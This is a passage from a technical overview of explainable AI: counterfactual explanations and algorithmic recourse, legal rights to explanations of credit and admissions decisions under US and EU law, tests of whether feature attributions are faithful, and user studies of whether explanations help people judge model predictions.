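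In the admissions classifier, a guarantee based on ranges covers much smaller shifts for the exam than for the grades. Passing the exam leaves the applicant 0.26 above the threshold in log-odds. The total has five terms, so the decision is safe if no term shifts by more than about 0.05. For the grades, the limit is about 0.9. The new prior shifts one term by 0.31, far more than the exam's guarantee allows.

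*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses an ensemble of plausible models. The user sets γ, the minimum average probability that the models must give the desired class. A generative model that has learned from the ensemble and the data distribution then proposes suitable cases. The user can change γ without retraining.

The admissions classifiers with the old and new priors can be treated as an ensemble of two. Their average probability is 0.526 for an applicant with the exam pass and 0.987 for one with the grades. If γ is 0.50, the exam pass qualifies, even though one of the two models would reject the applicant. It no longer qualifies if γ is 0.60.

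Such methods are hard to compare because each assumes its own kind of model change. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones under the same conditions, with four tabular datasets, five neural networks for each and eight kinds of model change. The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of change, and guarantees for small parameter changes revealed little about robustness to retraining. The paper also warns against interpreting a robustness score without the method's coverage and the distance of its counterfactuals, because a method can look robust if it produces counterfactuals only for easy cases or if its counterfactuals require very large changes.

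### Changing an input and acting in the world

Suppose the rejected applicant retakes the exam, passes and applies again. The original classifier gives a probability of admission of 0.1218, and the university rejects the applicant a second time. The counterfactual explanation was true, but it kept "first application" at "yes", and anyone who applies again has to answer "no". Getting the grades would have worked, because the probability of admission would have been 0.9057.

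Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat the features as independent. They argue that someone checking their record for a mistake wants to know what the decision would be with one entry corrected. They add that an accurate causal model is hard to build and to explain to a lay audience. These are good reasons when a person wants to contest a past decision, but they don't help someone planning what to do next.

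*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) studies recourse, meaning the actions a person can take to obtain a better decision. The paper treats an action as an intervention, which sets one variable and lets the effects spread to others, and looks for the smallest set of interventions that reverses the decision.

Consider a bank that scores applicants on income and savings, where higher income also leads to higher savings. The causal graph has arrows from income to savings, from income to the score and from savings to the score. In thousands of pounds, let

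savings = 0.3 × income + u

score = income + 5 × savings

The bank grants a loan at a score of 85 or more. The term u covers everything else that affects a person's savings, such as rent. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 6 scores 60. If only the income entry changes, it has to rise to 55 for the applicant to get the loan.

Finding out what would happen if the applicant really earned more takes three steps, which *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) calls abduction, intervention and prediction. Many authors call the second step "action".

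1. Abduction: use the known facts to work out u. Here u = 6 − 0.3 × 30 = −3, so this person saves £3,000 less than the income alone would predict.
2. Action: set income to the new value, say 40, and keep the equation for savings.
3. Prediction: calculate the consequences. Savings become 0.3 × 40 − 3 = 9, the score becomes 40 + 5 × 9 = 85, and the bank grants the loan.

An extra £10,000 of income is therefore enough, rather than the £25,000 in the ordinary counterfactual. Saving another £5,000 at the present income would also work. Ignoring side effects can just as easily make advice too optimistic, as with the second application to the university.

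The calculation depends on the equation for savings, which a bank rarely knows. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. For example, an equation in which savings rise by only 0.2 for each unit of income, with u equal to 0, also fits the applicant's present income and savings perfectly. Under that equation, an income of 40 would produce savings of 8 and a score of 80, which is too low.

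Karimi and colleagues propose two ways to choose actions that succeed with high probability. One averages over the possible equations, weighting each by how plausible it is given the data. If the two equations for savings were equally plausible, an income of £40,000 would have a 50% chance of success, while £42,500 would be enough under either. The other method makes no assumptions about the equations and estimates the average effect of an action on similar people. The effect on the applicant may still differ from that average, for instance because their rent is unusually high. In experiments, both methods gave more reliable recommendations than methods that ignored the uncertainty.

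### Specific reasons under US credit law

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people refused credit to the lender's specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covered the notices lenders must give when they base credit decisions on complex algorithms. A second circular, 2023-03, covered the use of sample forms for these notices. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

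The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents that day. According to *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a page by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the bureau did not question the content of any of them in its notice. Its stated policy was to avoid issuing guidance in general, and it planned to review whether to reinstate some documents. The Act still requires lenders to give specific reasons, but they can no longer rely on these two circulars as the bureau's current guidance.

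The phrase "specific reasons" seems to call for a list of the facts that counted against the applicant, which an attribution or a sufficient reason could provide. For the rejected university applicant, a sufficient reason would name the missing grades and the failed exam. A counterfactual that mentioned only the exam would omit the grades, which counted most heavily. An attribution would need a suitable baseline, and the phrase does not specify which one a lender should use.

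### The EU Court of Justice on credit scores

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found such a right in Article 15(1)(h), which gives people subject to automated decisions "meaningful information about the logic involved".

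A mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and other people's scores for comparison.

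According to the CJEU, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", however complex the calculation. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

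That last point sounds like a counterfactual explanation, and it supports the approach of Wachter and colleagues. But the judgment allows this kind of answer and does not require it, and one counterfactual may not be enough. The sentence "you would have been admitted if you had passed the exam" covers only one of the four features the university used. Listing the features and giving several counterfactuals would fit the judgment better.

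The words "actually applied" also make surrogate models risky as explanations. A linear rule can match every decision of the admissions classifier while weighing the features differently. If the university presented that rule as its procedure, it would describe a calculation it had not performed.

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to disclose more, arguing that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU decided that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not set a general rule denying access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret.

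The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA held that a score counts as an automated decision if the agency's client "draws strongly" on it. This largely prevents credit agencies from arguing that they only supply a score and that their clients make the decision.

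The judgment leaves open how many variations a company should report and whether it must consider what the person can change. The GDPR may also change, since proposed amendments are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that this right covers decisions in which a human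 takes part, while the GDPR's rule is limited to solely automated ones.

A counterfactual for the classifier alone would not fully answer such a request. If an admissions officer considers both the classifier's score and an interview, passing an exam might have raised the score above the threshold without changing the officer's mind. The university could provide an attribution or a counterfactual for the score, but it would also have to tell the applicant how the officer used it.

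The date this right takes effect is not entirely clear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. One exception delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not among the exceptions, so on the wording of the Act it has applied since 2 August 2026.

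But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. An applicant rejected by a university in 2026 could argue that Annex III already lists the relevant uses in education and that Article 86 is in force. The university could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027. The amended Article 113 leaves unclear whether Article 86 applies to these systems before then.

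## Tests of whether an attribution is faithful

A lender that must explain the procedure it actually applied needs to know whether its explanation is true of its model. Anyone can check an attribution for the admissions classifier against the terms of the sum, but a neural network has no list of true shares to compare an attribution with.

Looking at a heatmap doesn't show whether it is faithful either, because a faithful map and an unfaithful one can look the same. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heatmap for a photograph that a network has classified as a bird. If the map highlights the bird, the network may have used the bird, or it may have used something else and the attribution method highlighted the bird anyway. If the map highlights the background, either the network is flawed or the network is sound and the map is wrong.

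Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications on metrics that need no human judges and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Deng and colleagues note that none of these strategies is widely accepted as objective.

### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a way to detect some unfaithful methods without knowing the true attribution. If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. They took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers. After each step, they recalculated the maps and compared them with the originals. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes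 a variant that shuffles a layer's trained weights instead of replacing them.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The outlines stayed, but the signs became unrelated to the originals |

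Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map. Deng and colleagues cite a proof by Weili Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation recovers the input image and does not reflect how the network decides.

The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the map shows signed or absolute values. With a black baseline, black pixels always get an attribution of zero, so the outline of a handwritten digit survives even if the gradients are random. The rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Maps of absolute values still looked like the originals, so someone who saw only those could mistake a random network's map for a trained one's.

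In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks were over 95% accurate on the training images and no better than guessing on new ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for its class, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

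Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. This can happen in a network with one convolutional layer because the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even when the weights are random.

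*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the weight test's outcome depends on the images and the task. In a photograph of one large object, a good map can look much like a simple outline. The paper's revised test uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and two networks, one trained to name the digit and the other to name the shape. A map should highlight the object that determines the label and differ from the map of a random network. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test in 2018, but it passed this one, as did the plain gradient. Its earlier failure therefore does not extend to every task, and the revised test gives no reason to prefer either method.

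Adebayo and colleagues proposed their tests to rule methods out, and passing the test is only weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that reversed the sign of every true share would pass, because its output would change with the weights. Low similarity after randomisation shows only that the maps depend on the weights, but *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) infers from it that the regions its maps highlight are what the model sees.

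### Deleting and inserting pixels

If a map ranks the pixels correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should quickly lower the classifier's score, and restoring them to a blank image should quickly raise it. For an image of N pixels, the two usual measures are

deletion score = (1/N) × the sum, over k from 1 to N, of f(the image with its top k pixels replaced)

insertion score = (1/N) × the sum, over k from 1 to N, of f(a blank image with the top k pixels restored)

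Here f is the probability of the class. Each score is the area under a curve, and a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

The same calculation works for the applicant with all four features, if deleting a feature means changing it to "no". The table gives the probability of admission after each deletion.

| Order of deletion | One | Two | Three | Four | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
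| G, W, F, E | 0.5642 | 0.0060 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.143 |
| E, F, W, G | 0.9890 | 0.9057 | 0.0426 | 0.0002 | 0.484 |

The order that follows the log-odds does much better. But the test depends only on the order, so an attribution that made the grades a thousand times as important as work experience would get the same score as the true values of 5.57 and 5.38.

Schinagl and colleagues trained their method on these two measures and compared it with others on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows some of their results for ViT-B/16. Multiplying an image by the map fades out the parts with low shares. The last column shows the average percentage by which this lowers the classifier's score, and a smaller drop is better.

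| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9% |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 12.5% |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% |
| Schinagl and colleagues' method | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% |

MDA searches for the order that gives the best scores for each image. It beats ViT-CX on both curves but does far worse in the last column, so the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods.

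A more basic objection is that a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange. A map could then do well by finding the places where a hole disturbs the network most. Schinagl and colleagues trained their second network to rank square regions of varying size, because a network that ranked single pixels could have learned to exploit fine-grained artefacts that trigger weaknesses in the classifier. They also averaged the final scores over black, grey and blurred replacements. This makes the result depend less on any one replacement, but all three still produce unnatural images. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are proxies and are sensitive to the replacement.

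### Removing pixels and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to answer that objection. The method replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on such images, their unfamiliarity can't explain a loss of accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random pixels, the map's top-ranked pixels carry information about the class. Hooker and colleagues reported that several popular methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, did no better than ranking pixels at random.

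ROAR can misjudge a faithful attribution because it tests a different network from the one the map describes. Suppose the university stores two copies of each grade record and its classifier uses only the original. A faithful attribution assigns nothing to the copy. When ROAR removes the original and retrains the classifier, the new classifier learns to use the copy and is just as accurate, so ROAR would score the correct attribution as worthless. Neighbouring pixels often duplicate one another in a similar way.

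Removing pixels can also add information. If a map covers a bird exactly, replacing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise.

ROAR measures how much information about the class is lost when pixels are removed. This would help a hospital decide which measurements to stop collecting, but not a patient who wants to know how the existing network reached a result.

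### Planting a known cue

Researchers can also create a case where they know part of the answer. They might stamp a small mark on every training photograph of one class, train a network and see whether the attribution maps highlight the mark. They first need to confirm that the network uses the mark, for instance by adding it to other photographs and checking whether the prediction changes. A network may ignore part of what its designers planted, as in Vu and Thai's tests of PGM-Explainer.

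The images with a digit and a shape are a test of this kind, since the training labels determine which object matters. The main limitation of such tests is that a method that finds a compact mark in a corner may still be unreliable when several causes overlap. The two objects in these images occupy separate parts of the picture, whereas the shape and colour of a beak occupy the same pixels. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses a mark known to decide the prediction is unlikely to find one that nobody suspects.

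### An impossibility theorem

All of these tests examine particular methods on particular networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a limit on what a user can infer from the attributions of any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

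The theorem concerns local behaviour, meaning how the output responds when one feature moves within a small distance of its present value and the others stay fixed. A borrower might ask whether slightly higher savings would raise or lower a credit score. The user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two possible answers. There are three conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the case.
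- The baseline includes some values outside the small interval in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with either behaviour inside the interval and a few straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size with ReLUs satisfy this.

Under these conditions, whatever rule the user applies to the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the rule's worst-case probability of being right about models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the same probability for models with the other. No rule can make the two add up to more than 1, which is what tossing a coin gives (1/2 + 1/2).

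The proof is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness then fixes the attribution, because the only share has to equal f(x) − f(b). Let x be savings, with the applicant at x = 1 and the baseline at 0, and compare three models:

| Model | Behaviour near x = 1 | f(0) | f(1) | Share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x | rises | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| B: 1.5x up to 0.8, then 2 − x | falls | 0 | 1 | +1 |
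| C: 5 − 5.25x up to 0.8, then x | rises | 5 | 1 | −4 |

Savings has the same share in models A and B, although saving a little more would raise the score in A and lower it in B. A rule that predicts the direction of this change from the share alone must predict "rises" with the same probability for both models, so any gain in accuracy on one is a loss on the other. Models A and C behave identically near the applicant, yet their shares have opposite signs. Changing a model far from the applicant can produce any share without altering the model's behaviour near the applicant. This remains true when the share is averaged over many baselines, as in SHAP. The argument extends to many features, because a model may depend on only one of them, and linearity then gives that feature the same share as in the one-feature case.

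Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. Their result implies that a value near zero is not enough to support that conclusion. To check it, the researchers would have to drop the criterion and recalculate the estimate.

### Questions that escape the theorem

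The theorem does not rule out every use of attributions. A complete attribution still divides the difference in output between the case and the baseline, which is all that completeness guarantees. If the user knows that the model is linear, the third condition fails and the attribution reveals the model's behaviour. The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, since that is what it measures. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even here, because they depend on a baseline that may be far from the case.

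A worst-case result may seem too pessimistic for simple models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the share has the wrong sign across a family of them. The models are f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the case to be explained is x = 1. If xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1 over the baseline, the share has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models. For example, suppose that n = 2 and that, over the baseline, x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75. The share is then 0.25a − 1 and the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

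Their experiments used eight datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution showed which direction of change was better and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the case) could do better on simple tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but these tests treated single pixels as features, and people rarely use a heatmap to predict the effect of making one pixel slightly brighter.

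Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times. For example, a lender can find out whether more savings would help an applicant by calculating the score at twenty nearby levels of savings. The answer is reliable for the levels tested, but each new question needs new queries.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds that it is unsurprising if a linear summary fails for a highly non-linear model. It proves that attribution also fails for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes giving shares to groups of features rather than to individual ones. A group can show that two features matter together, but someone has to choose the groups or train a model to choose them.

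*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that every feature is placed above or below every other. If one classifier uses only the original grade record and another uses only the copy, they make identical decisions for every real applicant, but a faithful ranking puts the original first for one and the copy first for the other. A stable ranking is the same for both classifiers, so it must be wrong about one of them unless it ties the two records, which makes it incomplete. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked the proof.

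### What disagreement between methods shows

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues measured how often attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, the study compared six methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5.

Sarpong and Commey connect this disagreement with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which they say makes it mathematically unavoidable. But the theorem limits what a user can infer from a single complete and linear method, and it would hold even if everybody used the same one.

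Two attributions can differ without either being wrong, as with the four baselines for the rejected applicant. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their attributions are faithful, because LRP, gradient times input and integrated gradients must give the same shares on some networks.

### Robustness and faithfulness

Many researchers also test whether an attribution stays much the same when the input changes slightly. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that a network can process two images very differently even when they look almost identical to a person, and that the attribution ought to change in such cases. When they added random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image, the network misclassified about half of the altered copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

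Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is a proposed measure of the average distance between an image's attribution and those of other images, using only images that are close to the original and also get similar scores from the network. The method finds these images by training a generative network for each original, which takes about 46 seconds for a small colour picture and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

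To check OSR, Kiourti and colleagues compared a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of three datasets. The two X-ray networks were 94.5% and 76.5% accurate. Under an older measure called sensitivity, guided backpropagation was the third most robust method on the better X-ray network and the least robust on the worse one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both. They take this as evidence that OSR measures the attribution method separately from the quality of the network.

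However, the definition of a similar score is generous, allowing a difference of up to 5 before the score is converted to a probability. If the scores of the other classes stay the same, a difference of 5 changes the odds of the class by a factor of about 148.

Robustness is also no substitute for faithfulness. A program that drew the same map for every image would be perfectly robust. Kiourti and colleagues measured fidelity separately by removing random sets of features and calculating

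fidelity = the correlation, over the sets, between the sum of the removed features' shares and the fall in the output

Unlike the deletion score, this measure accounts for the size of the shares, but it also relies on altered images. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method, ahead of integrated gradients and gradient times input, but had the lowest fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. In Dembinsky and colleagues' framework, fidelity and continuity are separate qualities, alongside others such as parsimony, so an evaluation that reports only one of them is incomplete.

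### Changing the features inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attributions with the effects of direct changes inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The features were not words. They came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any one sentence. The experiment had five steps:

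1. GPT-2 read sentences from film reviews, and the autoencoder turned its activity at layer 7 into 32,768 features.
2. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a review was positive. One was linear and 76.1% accurate. The other was a small neural network and 73.5% accurate.
3. They calculated SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (measured from a baseline) for each probe's score, using 100 training sentences for comparison, and averaged the shares over 2,000 new sentences.
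4. They selected the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of validation sentences. They increased each one in turn at the last word or word fragment of the sentence, by an amount scaled to its usual size. They then let the rest of GPT-2 run and measured how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word had shifted. For comparison they used a run through the autoencoder with no feature changed, so that the autoencoder's own errors did not count as effects.
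5. They calculated rank correlations between the shares and the shifts. "Importance" compares their sizes, and "direction" compares them with their signs.

| Probe | Method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
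| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

For the linear probe, all three attribution methods give identical shares, so the table lists only SHAP. The importance correlations for SHAP and integrated gradients remained significant after correction for the number of tests, as did the correlation of 0.410 for the weights. However, a rank correlation of 0.256 accounts for less than 7% of the variation in the ranking of the effects. In repeated tests on random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction.

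On the neural-network probe, the three methods agreed with one another (0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that the methods have found the features that matter causally.

That conclusion is sound, but the experiment is a poor test of whether SHAP is faithful to the model it explains, because the shares describe the probe while the effects come from GPT-2. The SHAP values are exact for the linear probe, so the weak correlation must come partly from differences between the probe and GPT-2. A probe can rely on a feature that accompanies positive reviews even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to predict the next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because people who study such features usually want to understand the language model.

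The result for direction has a simpler explanation, at least for the linear probe. A feature's average share there is its weight multiplied by

average activation in the 2,000 new sentences − average activation in the 100 comparison sentences

Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so this difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is nearly random. Multiplying the weights by it makes their signs nearly random too, although the weights alone had a correlation of 0.410 with the effects. The near-zero figure is therefore little evidence about the direction of SHAP values for a single sentence.

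Xie and Al-Moubayed tested 100 single sentences by switching features off. Among the features active in a sentence, the linear probe's SHAP values for that sentence had a correlation of 0.144 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.311 for the averaged values. For importance, the averaged values did slightly better (0.285 compared with 0.202), but the difference was not significant. The values for single sentences therefore carry a little information about direction.

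The paper also tests attributions on pairs of sentences that differ in a known way. In some pairs, one sentence lacks the only word that expressed a sentiment in the other. In others, one sentence has an added clause, such as "it was" followed by a positive or negative word. GPT-2's preference moved the expected way in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions. An attribution's score is how often it rates a changed feature above a randomly chosen one, so guessing would score 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. The paper suggests that deleting a word spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. If so, an auditor who finds no feature with a large share of the attribution cannot conclude that nothing important is missing from the text.

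## Whether explanations help people judge decisions

An attribution could pass every test of faithfulness and still be no help to the doctor or loan officer who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to watch what people do with it. An explanation might help someone to:

- predict what the model will do
- notice when a prediction is wrong
- find a hidden flaw in the model
- make better decisions together with the model

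Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a heatmap might make it obvious which class the model favours without showing whether that class is right. Many studies also ask people how much they trust or like an explanation, or how well they think they understand it. These ratings don't measure any of the four abilities, because people can be satisfied with an explanation that didn't improve their judgement.

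### Predicting the model's output

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The studies tested Grad-CAM heatmaps and three image classifiers designed to be easier to interpret. BagNet adds up the evidence from small regions of an image, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with prototypes, which are patches taken from training images. Most of the studies used photographs of birds, because few people can name the species without help.

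In one task, participants saw a photograph and four heatmaps, one for each of four possible species, with the names hidden. They had to pick the species the model predicted and the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Heatmaps shown | Found the model's prediction | Found the correct species |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, model right | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| Grad-CAM, model wrong | 53.6% | 26.4% |
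| BagNet, model right | 50.4% | 45.6% |
| BagNet, model wrong | 30.0% | 32.0% |

The second row shows different results for two of the four abilities. When the model was wrong, participants could still often tell from the Grad-CAM maps which species it had chosen, but they identified the correct species hardly more often than by guessing.

The BagNet results are more surprising, because BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so participants only had to find the most strongly coloured of the four maps. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

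### Reading weights of evidence and factor arguments

Predicting an output doesn't require knowing the reasons for it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested whether people could find those reasons in a display of weights of evidence. In interviews, ten machine-learning practitioners used the display to answer questions about a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories, such as business and lifestyle. The researchers measured understanding by scoring the answers against a key written in advance, rather than relying on participants' own ratings.

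Weights of evidence are meant to keep people from neglecting base rates. In the tutorial, however, seven of the ten participants struggled with the starting probabilities, and most ended up ignoring or misusing them. In the main study, they could still answer questions that depended on those probabilities, perhaps because the tool also displayed the probability of each class.

Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative feature value. An article's sentiment score, for instance, can be negative and still count in favour of a category.

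The tool could also eliminate the categories in steps, with a separate set of weights for each step. Seven participants used these steps to answer accurately when asked why the forest had not chosen certain categories. The study shows that practitioners can learn to read the weights after a 40-minute tutorial, but it had only ten participants and no comparison group, so it doesn't show that they would have done worse with a different explanation.

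Sevilla and colleagues compared explanations by asking participants to rate their own understanding, but did not test it. The 25 participants came from the researchers' professional contacts in computer science and engineering, and only two were experienced users of Bayesian networks. The study used the Asia network, which models lung diseases, but did not recruit participants as clinicians.

Each participant saw two of three scenarios, with three explanations of each. The baseline stated how the findings changed the probability and showed the network before and after. The incremental method, an earlier technique by Evangelia Kyrimi and colleagues, sorted the important findings into those that supported the change and those that did not. The third explanation was a factor argument, which follows the evidence through the network step by step. The researchers excluded four people who misunderstood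 the task or spent less than 30 seconds on a page.

| | Baseline | Incremental | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped me understand (1 to 5) | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Votes for best explanation | 9 | 5 | 27 |

Ratings of understanding differed significantly, but factor arguments were not significantly easier to follow than the baseline. The 41 votes are not independent, because they came from 21 people who each judged two scenarios, but a lead of 27 to 9 is large.

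The ratings don't measure whether readers formed correct beliefs about the network. Factor arguments can understate strong evidence, such as a single abnormal X-ray, and a participant could still find the text clear and give it a 5. A test of understanding might have asked participants to predict how the probability would change with a different finding.

### Noticing a wrong prediction

In another HIVE task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The table gives the results for birds.

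| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants believed most predictions, right or wrong. With Grad-CAM, they were only about five percentage points more likely to believe a correct prediction than a wrong one.

Kim and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias and warn that explanations encourage trust even in wrong predictions. Their results show that participants trusted wrong predictions, but not that the explanations caused this trust, because no group judged the same predictions without explanations. The researchers had hidden the species names, so such a group would have had nothing to judge. Participants may have assumed that a computer is usually right. In that case, the explanations did not create the trust, although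 they did little to correct it.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE's treatment of the two prototype models. HIVE divided the prototypes by class and hid the activation values, which measure how strongly each prototype matched the image, although many such models use prototypes and activation values differently to reach a decision. HIVE also asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and such ratings differ greatly from person to person.

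These criticisms are fair, but the full explanations may be too complicated for most people. ProtoTree's bird model has 511 decision nodes, and pilot participants found its explanations overwhelming. In the simplified version, participants made only the last two decisions. They found the correct species 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though 86.5% of their answers about a simple decision tree were right. The comparisons themselves may be part of the difficulty, since participants' ratings of how similar a prototype was to the image had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's own scores.

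HIVE also shows that people's opinions of explanations can differ from how well they perform with them. The explanations did little to help participants find mistakes, but participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 on average after the task, and at 3.5 once they had seen their scores. They were then asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would prefer it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones such as driving.

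### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

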